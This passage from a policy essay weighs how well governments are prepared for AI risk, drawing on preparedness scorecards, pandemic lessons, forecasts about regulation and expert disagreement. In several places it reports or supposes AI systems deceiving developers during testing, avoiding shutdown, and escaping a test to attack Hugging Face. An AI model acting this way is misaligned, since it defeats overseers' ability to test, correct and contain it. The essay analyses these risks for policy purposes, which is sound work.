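If all 21 documents mentioned every risk and did nothing about any of them, the average would be 1, seven times as high as the excellent set's. An average of 0.64 therefore can't show whether governments are prepared. Recording the best score for each risk among the laws that apply in each country would be more informative. One of Franklin's findings still holds despite this objection. Eleven of the risks, including AI systems that deceive their developers and the coordination of governments in a crisis, score close to zero in all 21 documents.

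Secrecy also distorts the scores. The World Internet Conference's researchers answer "no" when they find no public evidence, so a government gets no credit for a good policy it keeps secret. Prabhakar and colleagues leave out any question they cannot answer from the public record and spread its weight across the others. This is fairer to secretive governments, but it can also inflate their scores. If the unpublished American review framework is weak, for example, leaving it out raises the American average. To see that something was left out, readers would have to notice the separate figure for how many questions the assessors could answer.

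### The best-prepared countries in the pandemic

Nobody can yet check whether scores for AI preparedness predict how well governments will respond. Researchers were able to check this for pandemics because a large scorecard of pandemic preparedness came out just before one.

The Global Health Security Index appeared on 24 October 2019, 45 days before the first suspected case of Covid-19. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and a centre at Johns Hopkins University produced it with the Economist Intelligence Unit, relying on public information, as the AI scorecards do. They gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for how well they could prevent, detect and respond to an outbreak, and for related conditions such as their health systems. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. Yamey and Wenham, in *The U.S. and U.K. Were the Two Best Prepared Nations*, asked what had gone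 wrong in both countries. The United States had ranked near the bottom for access to health care, but its strengths in other areas had outweighed this in the overall score.

The index performed very badly in early comparisons. Gisselquist and Vaccaro (2021) reported that the countries with the highest ratings had the most Covid deaths in the first year of the pandemic. Taken literally, this would mean that preparation increased deaths.

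Much of the explanation lies in the data. Covid was much more dangerous to old people, and rich countries, which tend to score well, have older populations. They also count deaths better. Suppose Covid kills 5,000 people in a well-prepared country that records 90% of Covid deaths, and 10,000 in a badly prepared country of the same size that records 20%. The official figures will be 4,500 and 2,000, so the first country will seem to have done more than twice as badly, although half as many people died there.

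Nuzzo and Ledesma (2023), in *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly*, used data adjusted for differences in age and in how countries track the disease. The result reversed, and better-prepared countries had lower death rates. But the United States, with more than a million deaths, did far worse than other countries with high scores. Nuzzo and Ledesma still do not fully understand why it made so little use of its advantages. Nuzzo helped lead the development of the index, so she is not a neutral judge, but any fair comparison has to make these adjustments.

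A second group, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, made similar adjustments in a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. The two studies used different outcomes, since the first used deaths across the whole population, which depend on both of these measures. Their disagreement also suggests that any benefit of a high score is small enough that detecting it depends on the method.

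This evidence gives some support to optimists about AI. Preparedness on paper may well help on average, and the early impression that it was useless or harmful was probably wrong. But a score that is right on average is much less useful for AI than for pandemics. A virus reaches nearly every country, so a score that is right about most of them is useful. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI scorecard that is wrong about those two could fail where it matters most, even if it is right about 22 other countries.

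Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem as counts of deaths. Once the European Union and American states collect incident reports, they will appear to have more AI incidents than places that collect none. A critic could then cite the figures as proof that regulation doesn't work.

### Preparing for influenza

Britain ranked second on the index despite a more specific mistake in its pandemic planning. An influenza pandemic topped the government's risk register, its official list of possible emergencies, from 2008 to 2020. Officials correctly expected a pandemic, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease while they had no symptoms, as many did with Covid.

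Spread by people who felt well made much of the planning useless. Telling people with symptoms to stay at home does a lot of good if only they spread the disease. If people who feel well spread it too, a government needs to test on a huge scale and trace contacts quickly, and Britain had not prepared to do either. The official inquiry into the pandemic concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Yet an assessor in 2019 would have found that Britain had a pandemic plan, a lead department and a record of exercises.

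AI scorecards can make the same mistake. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped during a test. Governments and assessors had concentrated on testing models before release, because many people expected the danger to begin when a company released a model. None of the World Internet Conference's 130 questions covers how securely a developer isolates a model while testing it, although the researchers collected evidence until the end of August, after the attack. Prabhakar and colleagues include a criterion for containment, which counts for 4% of the total score.

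An official review of Britain's risk planning recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios, which is also the idea behind capability-based planning. Britain has not fully followed this advice for AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its risk register treats AI as a long-term influence on other dangers rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

### Measuring behaviour and outcomes

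Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that later researchers compare their scores with enforcement actions, compliance records, incident data and public complaints. Besides the rate and severity of incidents, a scorecard built from such evidence would need to cover questions like these:

- What share of serious incidents did companies report, and how quickly?
- When outside testers found a serious fault, how often did the developer fix it before releasing the model?
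- How often did a model turn out to have a dangerous ability that official tests had missed?
- In an unannounced drill, how long did officials take to find and stop every copy of a harmless program that stood in for an escaped model?

The first question looks impossible, because nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept quiet about. Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty with undetected cases of a disease, and they often solve it by comparing two lists. Suppose companies report 40 incidents in a year and independent researchers find 30, of which 12 are also on the companies' list. Companies have then reported 12 of the 30 incidents that the researchers know about, or 40%. If that share holds for all incidents, the total is:

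40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The method assumes that companies and researchers find incidents independently. If the researchers mostly learn of incidents that companies have already disclosed, the two lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Even so, a rough estimate would let people compare Europe with a country that has no reporting law, without Europe looking worse because its law reveals more incidents.

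Drills are the best available substitute for seeing how a government handles a real emergency. Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment was a step toward this kind of testing. It covered all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities, and for the first time a red team, a group whose job is to look for weaknesses, challenged the findings. The assessment is not specific to AI, but the same method could be used to test the response to an escaped model.

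The absence of an AI catastrophe since 2022 is only weak evidence that governments have the danger under control. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, four years would still pass without one about two times in three (0.9^4 ≈ 66%). Smaller failures and near misses happen more often and are more informative, provided that companies report them. If a government punishes every company that admits a mistake, companies will soon report fewer of them. American aviation officials deal with this problem by promising leniency to pilots who report their own errors, as long as the errors were not deliberate.

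Little of this evidence exists for 2026, and what does exist does not match Europe's high scores for legal force. For example, European officials learned of the July attack from a blog post. An optimist can reasonably answer that companies will behave differently now that the Commission can fine them. If officials are still learning about serious incidents from blog posts at the end of 2027, the pessimists will have been right that the law changed little.

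## Whether to judge today's response or the direction it is taking

Anyone who gives the Commission until the end of 2027 to show results is judging the direction of Europe's response, because the evidence on today's response is still poor. Many optimists judge every government this way. They agree that today's rules would be too weak for much more capable AI, but they expect stronger rules by the time such AI exists. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, set out this view at length in November 2023, soon after Biden signed his executive order on AI.

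### An inattentive humanity

Barnett thought many stories about AI catastrophe made what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity, that governments and the public will fail to notice the danger or do almost nothing about it unless a few worried researchers step in. In one scenario from 2022, an AI model tries to found a cult that would free it from its data centre, another model hacks a large computing cluster, and the public forgets such news as quickly as news of an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, who had named this way of thinking "sleepwalk bias" in 2016, found the scenario implausible. He argued that people understand oil spills, but would be much more frightened by a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year.

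The premise had made more sense when people imagined AI differently. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team working in a basement on an AI that becomes able to improve itself, after which he expected events to take weeks or hours. No government would regulate a project it had never heard of. Some of Barnett's readers replied that the basement was a way to discuss how fast AI might improve, and was never a forecast of who would build it. But by 2023 large companies were releasing their models to the public, and governments had responded with hearings, a summit and an executive order while AI had still done little harm. Barnett inferred that rules would become stricter and broader as capabilities and public fear grew. He gave three reasons:

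- People think ahead and often, though not always, rely on well-informed experts.
- AI will improve continuously over years, so researchers will have time to study failures in weaker models and demonstrate them to others.
- People naturally care about not being killed by AI.

Barnett applied the argument to a problem that safety researchers expected governments to miss. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during testing but has other aims, which it pursues once it can get away with it. Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in the AI safety community, had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing system that such a model could not fool. Barnett put the chance at 60–90% that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a realistic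 simulation, examine its inner workings for hidden motives, or use a second model as a lie detector. He raised the estimate to 75–94% assuming that AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives before 2035.

Barnett's claim was about the direction of the response. When readers objected that the policies of 2023 were too weak, he answered that he had never called them sufficient. He was predicting how well society would respond at each stage, given the evidence and AI capabilities at the time. He also expected some of the rules to be bad, and cited the 1998 copyright law as an example of legislators getting technology wrong. He advised people worried about AI to spend less effort on raising the alarm and more on the quality of the rules.

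### Who made the progress happen

The most common reply was that the progress of 2023 came from hard work by people worried about extreme risks, and that it would stop if they relaxed. Barnett thought the timing pointed to another cause, since governments had acted when language models became impressive.

One participant suggested looking at China, where campaigners against existential risk had less influence. China and the European Union had both started writing AI rules before ChatGPT's release, when few people were discussing extinction. This supports Barnett on whether governments regulate AI at all, but much less on whether they address the gravest dangers. The same participant thought campaigners had clearly influenced parts of Biden's order, which would otherwise have looked more like the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a document about matters such as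 privacy and discrimination.

The lobbying of 2026 fits both accounts. On 16 September a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards, independent audits and the protection of stronger state laws, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which work almost entirely on preventing human extinction, as well as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which were founded for other purposes. The demand for rules has spread well beyond the original campaigners, but they still do much of the organising.

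Other respondents accepted that governments had become more active but doubted that they would act on the right things. The Bletchley declaration barely mentioned loss of control. One reader passed on a remark from the summit that almost nobody there had discussed agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, perhaps because the agents of 2023 were mediocre. Less than three years later, agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Several people also doubted that a law could require a reliable test for deception when no researcher knew how to build one. A few thought AI would be so hard to control that only steps towards a halt would encourage them.

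### Whether danger makes people rally

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, made a related argument in a June 2025 interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman put the chance that AI would destroy human civilisation at about 10% and asked for Pichai's estimate, but Pichai did not give a figure. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but said he was optimistic. He said a company can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards one goal, but humanity is very hard to organise that way. However, he argued that if the risk of doom became high enough, everyone would have the same reason to prevent it, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect".

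The direction of a government's response depends on the danger people perceive, which can differ from the real danger. A model that hides its aims during testing makes the world more dangerous without alarming anyone. Warnings can also fail because people distrust whoever gives them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote about the danger in September 2026, many people took his post for a public-relations blunder or fear marketing before the company's share sale.

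Yudkowsky and Soares raise a different objection on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that people in the industry expect regulation to solve the problem, while policymakers in Washington expect the companies to have their AI under control. They cite Pichai as someone on the technical side who expects others to act. An adviser told them in June 2025 that most of Congress did not believe the companies' statements that they were working on superintelligence.

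Game theorists study a simple version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma. Several groups all suffer a loss L unless at least one of them pays a cost c to prevent it, and each would prefer another to pay. If there are n groups and all of them reason in the same way, then:

chance that nobody acts = (c ÷ L)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

If acting sets a group back a tenth as much as the loss would, the chance that nobody acts is 1% with two groups and about 8% with ten. If the loss is ten times as large, the chance with ten groups falls to 0.6%. Pichai is right that higher stakes make inaction less likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that having more people to wait for makes it more likely. But the formula assumes that everyone can see the loss coming and that one volunteer is enough. Both assumptions may be false for AI. Legislators can't make a model safe if nobody knows how, and one careful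 company can't restrain its competitors.

At the end of September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking for regulation, while the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government and the companies were each still leaving much of the job of managing AI risk to the other.

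### What has happened since 2023

Barnett had cited Biden's order as a clear sign that society would take AI risk seriously, but Trump revoked it within 15 months. Another participant in the 2023 discussion had estimated a 40% chance that respected safety researchers would call the order largely unhelpful or disappointing by late 2025. The revocation came before then, so nobody found out how well the order would have worked.

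The federal government also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a task force to do this started work in January 2026. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* lists the constitutional question as still open. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) gave only a 25% chance that a federal rule would require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029.

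Barnett's argument implied that federal policy should tighten as AI models improved. Models improved greatly during this period but policy loosened, which is the best evidence against him. Europe's delay is weaker evidence because it left the duties on frontier models in place.

The trend then reversed again. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws despite pressure from Washington. The Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* had predicted that Trump would probably restore some of what he revoked, and in June 2026 he restored some of it in voluntary form. Weeks later, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* still gave only a 21% chance that the U.S. would adopt a measure meeting its criteria in 2026, and listed the "watered down" order among the reasons for a low estimate.

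The three bills before Congress would go much further than Biden's order. None of them would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous work almost as soon as the bill passed. Officials could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let them ban its full automation.

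Humanity no longer seems inattentive to AI risk. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But attention does not always lead to action. According to eNCA, after a week of warnings in September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, and House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that emergency legislation would make the US lose the race to China. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

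The events of 2026 support Pichai's claim fairly well, at least in a weaker form. Officials and legislators reacted within months once the hacking ability of Mythos, and then the escapes in July, made the danger visible. But the administration's measures were voluntary or improvised, and the bills have not become law. How much governments do about a visible danger seems to depend a lot on who is in office when it appears.

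### The forecast about deception

No American rule yet requires what Barnett predicted. The closest is California's SB 53, which requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The law does not require them to test for such deception.

Early in 2026, the Manifold prediction market page *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed an 82% chance that the United States would adopt rules with mechanisms for uncovering deception before 2035, well within Barnett's range. It also listed an 82% chance of testing requirements for frontier models by 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% that Metaculus showed for mandatory federal checks by January 2029. Neither figure deserves much weight, because the questions differ (state rules might count on Manifold) and Manifold's traders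 bet with play money.

The 2035 deadline is a bigger problem for anyone citing the forecast as evidence that the response is adequate. If Congress required tests for deception in 2034, Barnett would have been right, but if models capable of serious deception had been in wide use since 2029, the rules would have come five years late. His higher estimate for a world where transformative AI arrives early has the same weakness, because it does not specify that the rules come before the AI. An optimist who calls a trajectory adequate has to predict that the rules will arrive in time.

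### A response that improves and falls behind

Imagine a country with ten AI systems that could cause a serious accident, and inspectors who can properly check two of them. Each year companies add five more such systems, and the government hires enough people to check three more. After t years:

systems that need checking = 10 + 5t

systems that inspectors check = 2 + 3t

| Year | Need checking | Checked | Unchecked | Share checked |
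|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 14 | 44% |
| 4 | 30 | 14 | 16 | 47% |

These invented numbers show how two honest people can describe the same trajectory in opposite ways. An optimist can point out that inspectors check seven times as many systems as at the start, and that the share of systems checked has more than doubled. A pessimist can point out that twice as many systems go unchecked. If each unchecked system has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and checked systems are safe, the yearly chance of at least one accident rises from about 8% to 15%. The number of unchecked systems is the better measure for dangers where a single failure would be disastrous.

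The result is worse if the number of dangerous systems doubles every year while inspectors still check only three more each year. The share they check rises from 20% to 25% in the first year, so the government seems to be catching up, but by year four it has fallen to 9%. This is why so much depends on Barnett's second reason, his assumption that AI would improve gradually enough for people to learn from each generation of models. One reader replied that regulation could not keep up if AI began to improve itself without human help.

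A new law usually strengthens the response in a single step. Suppose that in year four the country passes a law that lets inspectors check ten more systems but takes effect 18 months later. During the wait, the number of unchecked systems grows from 16 to 19. The law then cuts it to nine. Three and a half years later, if nothing else changes, it is back at 16. To eliminate the backlog within four years of passing the law, the government would instead have to add nine checks a year from the time it passes, three times the old rate. The automatic rules that Bengio and colleagues recommended would help, because they can tighten without a new vote each time.

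Legal scholars call the mismatch in speed between technology and law the pacing problem. It affected *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark's proposal for governing AI. They released the first version in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI's GPT-2, and noted in the 2026 version that several major generations of language models had appeared since.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

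The number of bills will say little about who was right, since Congress had plenty of them in 2026. A period without a catastrophe will not say much either. These observations would be more useful:

| Question | Would favour optimists about the trajectory | Would favour pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a federal law? | Binding tests of frontier models are in force | Bills have lapsed, or only voluntary accords remain |
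| Do rules last? | State laws survive in court, and weaker federal rules do not replace them | Courts or Congress remove them while models keep improving |
| What happens after the next serious incident? | Governments tighten rules within months and keep them | Officials improvise restrictions and drop them when attention fades |
| Do rules cover deception? | Required tests catch most models that researchers have secretly trained to deceive | Developers can pass by asking a model ordinary questions |
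| Is oversight catching up? | Outside testers examine a larger share of new models before companies use them internally, and fewer go unexamined | More models go unexamined each year |

The dispute over credit needs a different test, which is whether countries with few campaigners against existential risk adopt strict rules on loss of control. If they do, Barnett will have been right that governments do this by default. If such rules appear only where campaigners are strong, those who told him that progress depends on campaigners' work will have the better case.

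The federal bill has the earliest deadline. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it becomes law, so Congress would have to pass it by the end of June 2027 for them to be in force by the end of 2028. Even if the bill became law later in 2027, most of its protections would not apply to frontier models until 2029.

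## How beliefs about the danger and difficulty of AI change the verdict

Passing the SAFE AI Act on time would reassure some pessimists. Others do not believe that inspectors and safety standards can make very capable AI safe, so they would see even a well-enforced law as a failure. People who are not pessimists think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever governments do, and a weak law would satisfy them. These groups disagree about the technology, so more facts about governments cannot settle the disagreement.

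### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from the two sides to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers, many of them suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The organisers picked people because they disagreed, so the results cannot show how common either view is.

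Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held about 35 one-hour video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

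| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The 0.12% is the sceptics' estimate behind the earlier calculations of how much governments should spend.

Little of even this small change came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited growing attention from policymakers and the public. One went from 60% to 30% because a slowdown or stop to AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt some useful regulation. The third went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. This person was the middle forecaster of the 11, so the entire fall in the group's median came from one person's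 reaction to the news.

Misunderstanding does not explain the gap either. When the organisers asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, their lists largely matched.

### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the written arguments were about how soon AI will become powerful enough, whether it will have goals that lead it to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

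Both the concerned participants and the sceptics gave a chance of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics thought that robots would lag behind, that a few important tasks would still need people, and that businesses would adopt the technology slowly. Legislators have less than twenty years to act if the first date is right, and more than four centuries if the second is, which is enough for a great deal of trial and error.

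The two groups' estimates are much closer over a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group put the chance that AI will cause extinction, halve the population or cause widespread misery in the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

The dispute about goals is mainly about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system can usually advance its goal, whatever it is, by acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. People might be an obstacle to both. The concerned group found this persuasive. Sceptics accepted that it could happen but saw no evidence that it was likely, and pointed out that very few of the goals an AI might have require anyone's death.

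Sceptics also stressed how widely people are scattered. One noted that in Papua New Guinea alone, more than seven million people, most of the population, live by subsistence farming in the countryside. Concerned participants replied that a system much cleverer than people would find methods nobody has thought of. This disagreement explains only part of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing at least 60% of humanity within five years, which could leave billions alive, the medians were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

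The last dispute is about government response itself. Sceptics expected people and governments to react and limit the damage once AI began to cause harm. One of the study's moderators gave self-driving cars as an example of regulators slowing a new technology. Concerned participants cited nuclear weapons and climate change as problems that governments had handled badly. They added that rules usually come after an incident and that competition rewards companies for taking risks.

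A low forecast of the risk can therefore already include a good government response. One participant described a "warning paradox" in which the more people worry about AI, the more they do about it, and the lower the risk becomes. The sceptics' 0.12% is a poor argument for governments doing less, because the response they are expected to make is one of the reasons the figure is so low.

### Why the best test would settle so little

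The organisers and participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts, and looked for ones that would be settled by 2030. The best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

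| | Blake's forecast of catastrophe | Yael's forecast | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find these abilities, and Yael 31.5%. The study combines the two into about 22%, so the gap they should expect after the answer is:

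0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about 5% smaller than the present gap (5.35% on the study's own logarithmic scale). Bad news would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They should expect to end up closer only because good news is more likely and would make Yael a little less worried.

No question about the next few years could easily have done much better. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might make later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of moving to 1%, since 10% × 1% is 0.1%. Seventy years of uncertainty would also remain after 2030.

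Sceptics trusted demonstrations more than theory, so the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is the kind of evidence they asked for. But breaking out of a test is not enough to meet the criteria of the question, which stays open until the end of 2030.

Some other forecasts can already be checked. Participants estimated the chance that AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030, from a list that included the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this 20% and the median concerned participant 10%. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November 2026. In the institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both sides therefore underestimated progress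 in mathematics, with the sceptics closer on the first question and the experts closer on the second. This is weak evidence about who is right on catastrophe, and participants had said that a solution to one of the famous problems would barely change their forecasts of catastrophe.

### When only a halt would reassure

When Barnett argued in 2023 that governments were paying attention, one reader replied that the real disagreement was about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Engineers who build something dangerous can normally explain how it works and predict what it will do, but AI developers cannot yet do this. The reader thought that, until they can, few measures short of a halt would make AI much safer. The reader found the new policies of 2023 slightly encouraging, but only because they made it a little more likely that governments would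 one day agree to stop.

Barnett partly agreed with this diagnosis. He said his objections to pause proposals often came from a different view of how hard alignment is, rather than from any view about how society would respond.

The forecasting study offers some support. Participants estimated the probability of various events by 2030 and the risk of catastrophe if each one happened. The table gives group medians.

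| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned group | Chance, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| The US adopts at least five of twelve proposed AI policies | 36% | 50% | 18% | 28% |
| Countries enforce a pause of six months or more | 5% | 3% | 9% | 22% |
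| Researchers find a convincing solution to alignment in theory | 5% | 5% | 2% | 24% |

The concerned group thought a testing law very likely and sceptics thought it unlikely, but neither group expected it to change their forecasts. Whether Congress will require testing is therefore not their main disagreement. Near the end of 2026, the United States still has no such federal law, so the concerned group may have been too optimistic about government on this question.

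These figures don't isolate the effect of each policy, because participants seem to have considered what else would be true in a world that adopted it. For example, rival countries that had enforced a pause would probably cooperate well in other ways. Participants also predicted their own reactions poorly. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts that same spring because officials and the public had started paying attention. The largest drop, from 60% to 30%, is easier to understand, because that participant thought a slowdown or a stop had become more likely.

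### The same law, opposite conclusions

Two people can agree on how a new law will affect later policy and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it helps. Suppose Maria and Tom agree that a set of AI laws passed by Congress would raise the chance of lasting moderate regulation from 30% to 70%, but lower the chance of a halt from 6% to 2%, because voters would relax and legislators would move on to other things. Both think a halt would have a 90% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that doing neither would fail to prevent one. They disagree only about whether moderate regulation would be enough. Maria thinks the chance is 90%, and Tom thinks it is 5%.

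Their confidence in an adequate response is:

chance of moderate regulation × chance it is enough + chance of a halt × chance it is enough

| | Before the laws | After the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.90 ≈ 32% | 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.90 ≈ 65% |
| Tom | 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.90 = 6.9% | 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 5.3% |

Maria's confidence doubles and Tom's falls by almost a quarter, though neither has made a mistake. With these numbers, anyone who gives moderate regulation less than a 9% chance of being enough should become more pessimistic when the laws pass.

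A third person, Priya, thinks AI is fairly easy to control and that there is an 85% chance that no regulation would be needed. If she agrees with Maria about everything else, the laws raise her confidence only from 87% to 89%. She might reasonably call the government response adequate both before and after the laws, and wonder why the other two care so much.

Tom's pessimism depends on the assumption that moderate laws make a halt less likely. If they lowered the chance of a halt by only two points instead of four, he would become very slightly more hopeful. If they raised it from 6% to 8%, his confidence would go up to 10.7%. The chance of a halt might well rise, because a government that has inspectors inside the companies and can issue emergency orders is better placed to stop dangerous work. Maria and Tom could usefully debate this even if they never agree about alignment.

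In the study, even people in the same camp sometimes reacted in opposite ways to the same possibility. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Vincent, a concerned participant, put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if it did and 14% if it did not, reasoning that AI powerful enough to transform the economy would also be dangerous. Stella, another concerned participant, put the risk at 1% if it did and 20% if it did not. She reasoned that the question counted only output from AI under human control, so such growth would show that people had learned to control very capable systems.

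### Motivated reasoning and loyalty to a group

People also reach opposite conclusions for worse reasons. In motivated reasoning, a person looks for arguments that support a conclusion they already want. Group loyalty leads people to believe what their friends and colleagues believe. A person influenced by either could sound exactly like Tom or Maria.

The main evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed several threats to humanity for four months. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions so distant that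 they were unlikely to be shown wrong. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit this explanation.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Someone who sincerely expects AI to seem manageable until it suddenly is not would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. People may overestimate others' worry because they spend time mostly with worried people. The failure to agree is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because discussion gave participants very little new information about what AI will do, and careful people who start far apart should stay far apart if they learn almost nothing new.

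In the 2023 study, the most informative question for each group, among those that would be resolved by 2030, was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried.

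The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is less likely to be loyalty than a reasonable inference that when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something important. The institute does not rule out social pressure, and it leaves open how much of the disagreement comes from motives other than seeking the truth. A few participants did respond to the other side. One sceptic raised a forecast partly because they learned that someone else's was higher than expected, but lowered it again after later events.

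*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, uses several language models to break down arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast into definitions, facts, causal claims and moral values. It finds no significant moral disagreement. On existential risk, the two sides differ mainly over whether designers determine how complex systems behave or whether unplanned behaviour emerges. This is close to the disagreement about alignment that Barnett's critic described. But the method can only show which reasons people give, and someone whose real motive was money or loyalty would probably make causal claims too.

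Anyone can use arithmetic to check their own reasoning for bias. Before the vote, Maria and Tom should write down how confident they will be if the laws pass and if they fail. Suppose both give the laws a one-in-four chance. Their confidence today has to equal the average of their confidence after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, so failure should leave Maria at about 22%, down from 32%, and Tom at 7.4%, up from 6.9%. A pessimist who would lose hope whether the laws passed or failed is not following the evidence, and neither is an optimist who would be encouraged either way. A biased person could pass this test, but failing it is a clear sign that something is wrong.

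In a similar check of the study's participants, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for sets of forecasts that contradicted one another or implied impossible certainty, and had to discard only 13 out of 647. Simple inconsistency was therefore seldom the reason the two groups disagreed.

### Whether 1% and 25% call for the same policy

Blake, the sceptic in the typical pair, put the chance that AI would kill at least 60% of humanity at 1.5%. But Blake wrote in a forum discussion that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of this should lead to the same policy, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The moderator strongly agreed. Other sceptics made similar remarks, and one said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People can therefore think catastrophe unlikely and still judge the government response inadequate.

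Blake is right about a lot of policy. A 1% risk is enough to justify spending much more than governments have, if the spending works. It also justifies precautions that impose little burden, such as testing and incident reports. But a halt would delay or prevent whatever good AI might do, so whether it is justified depends on how large the risk is and how hard AI is to control.

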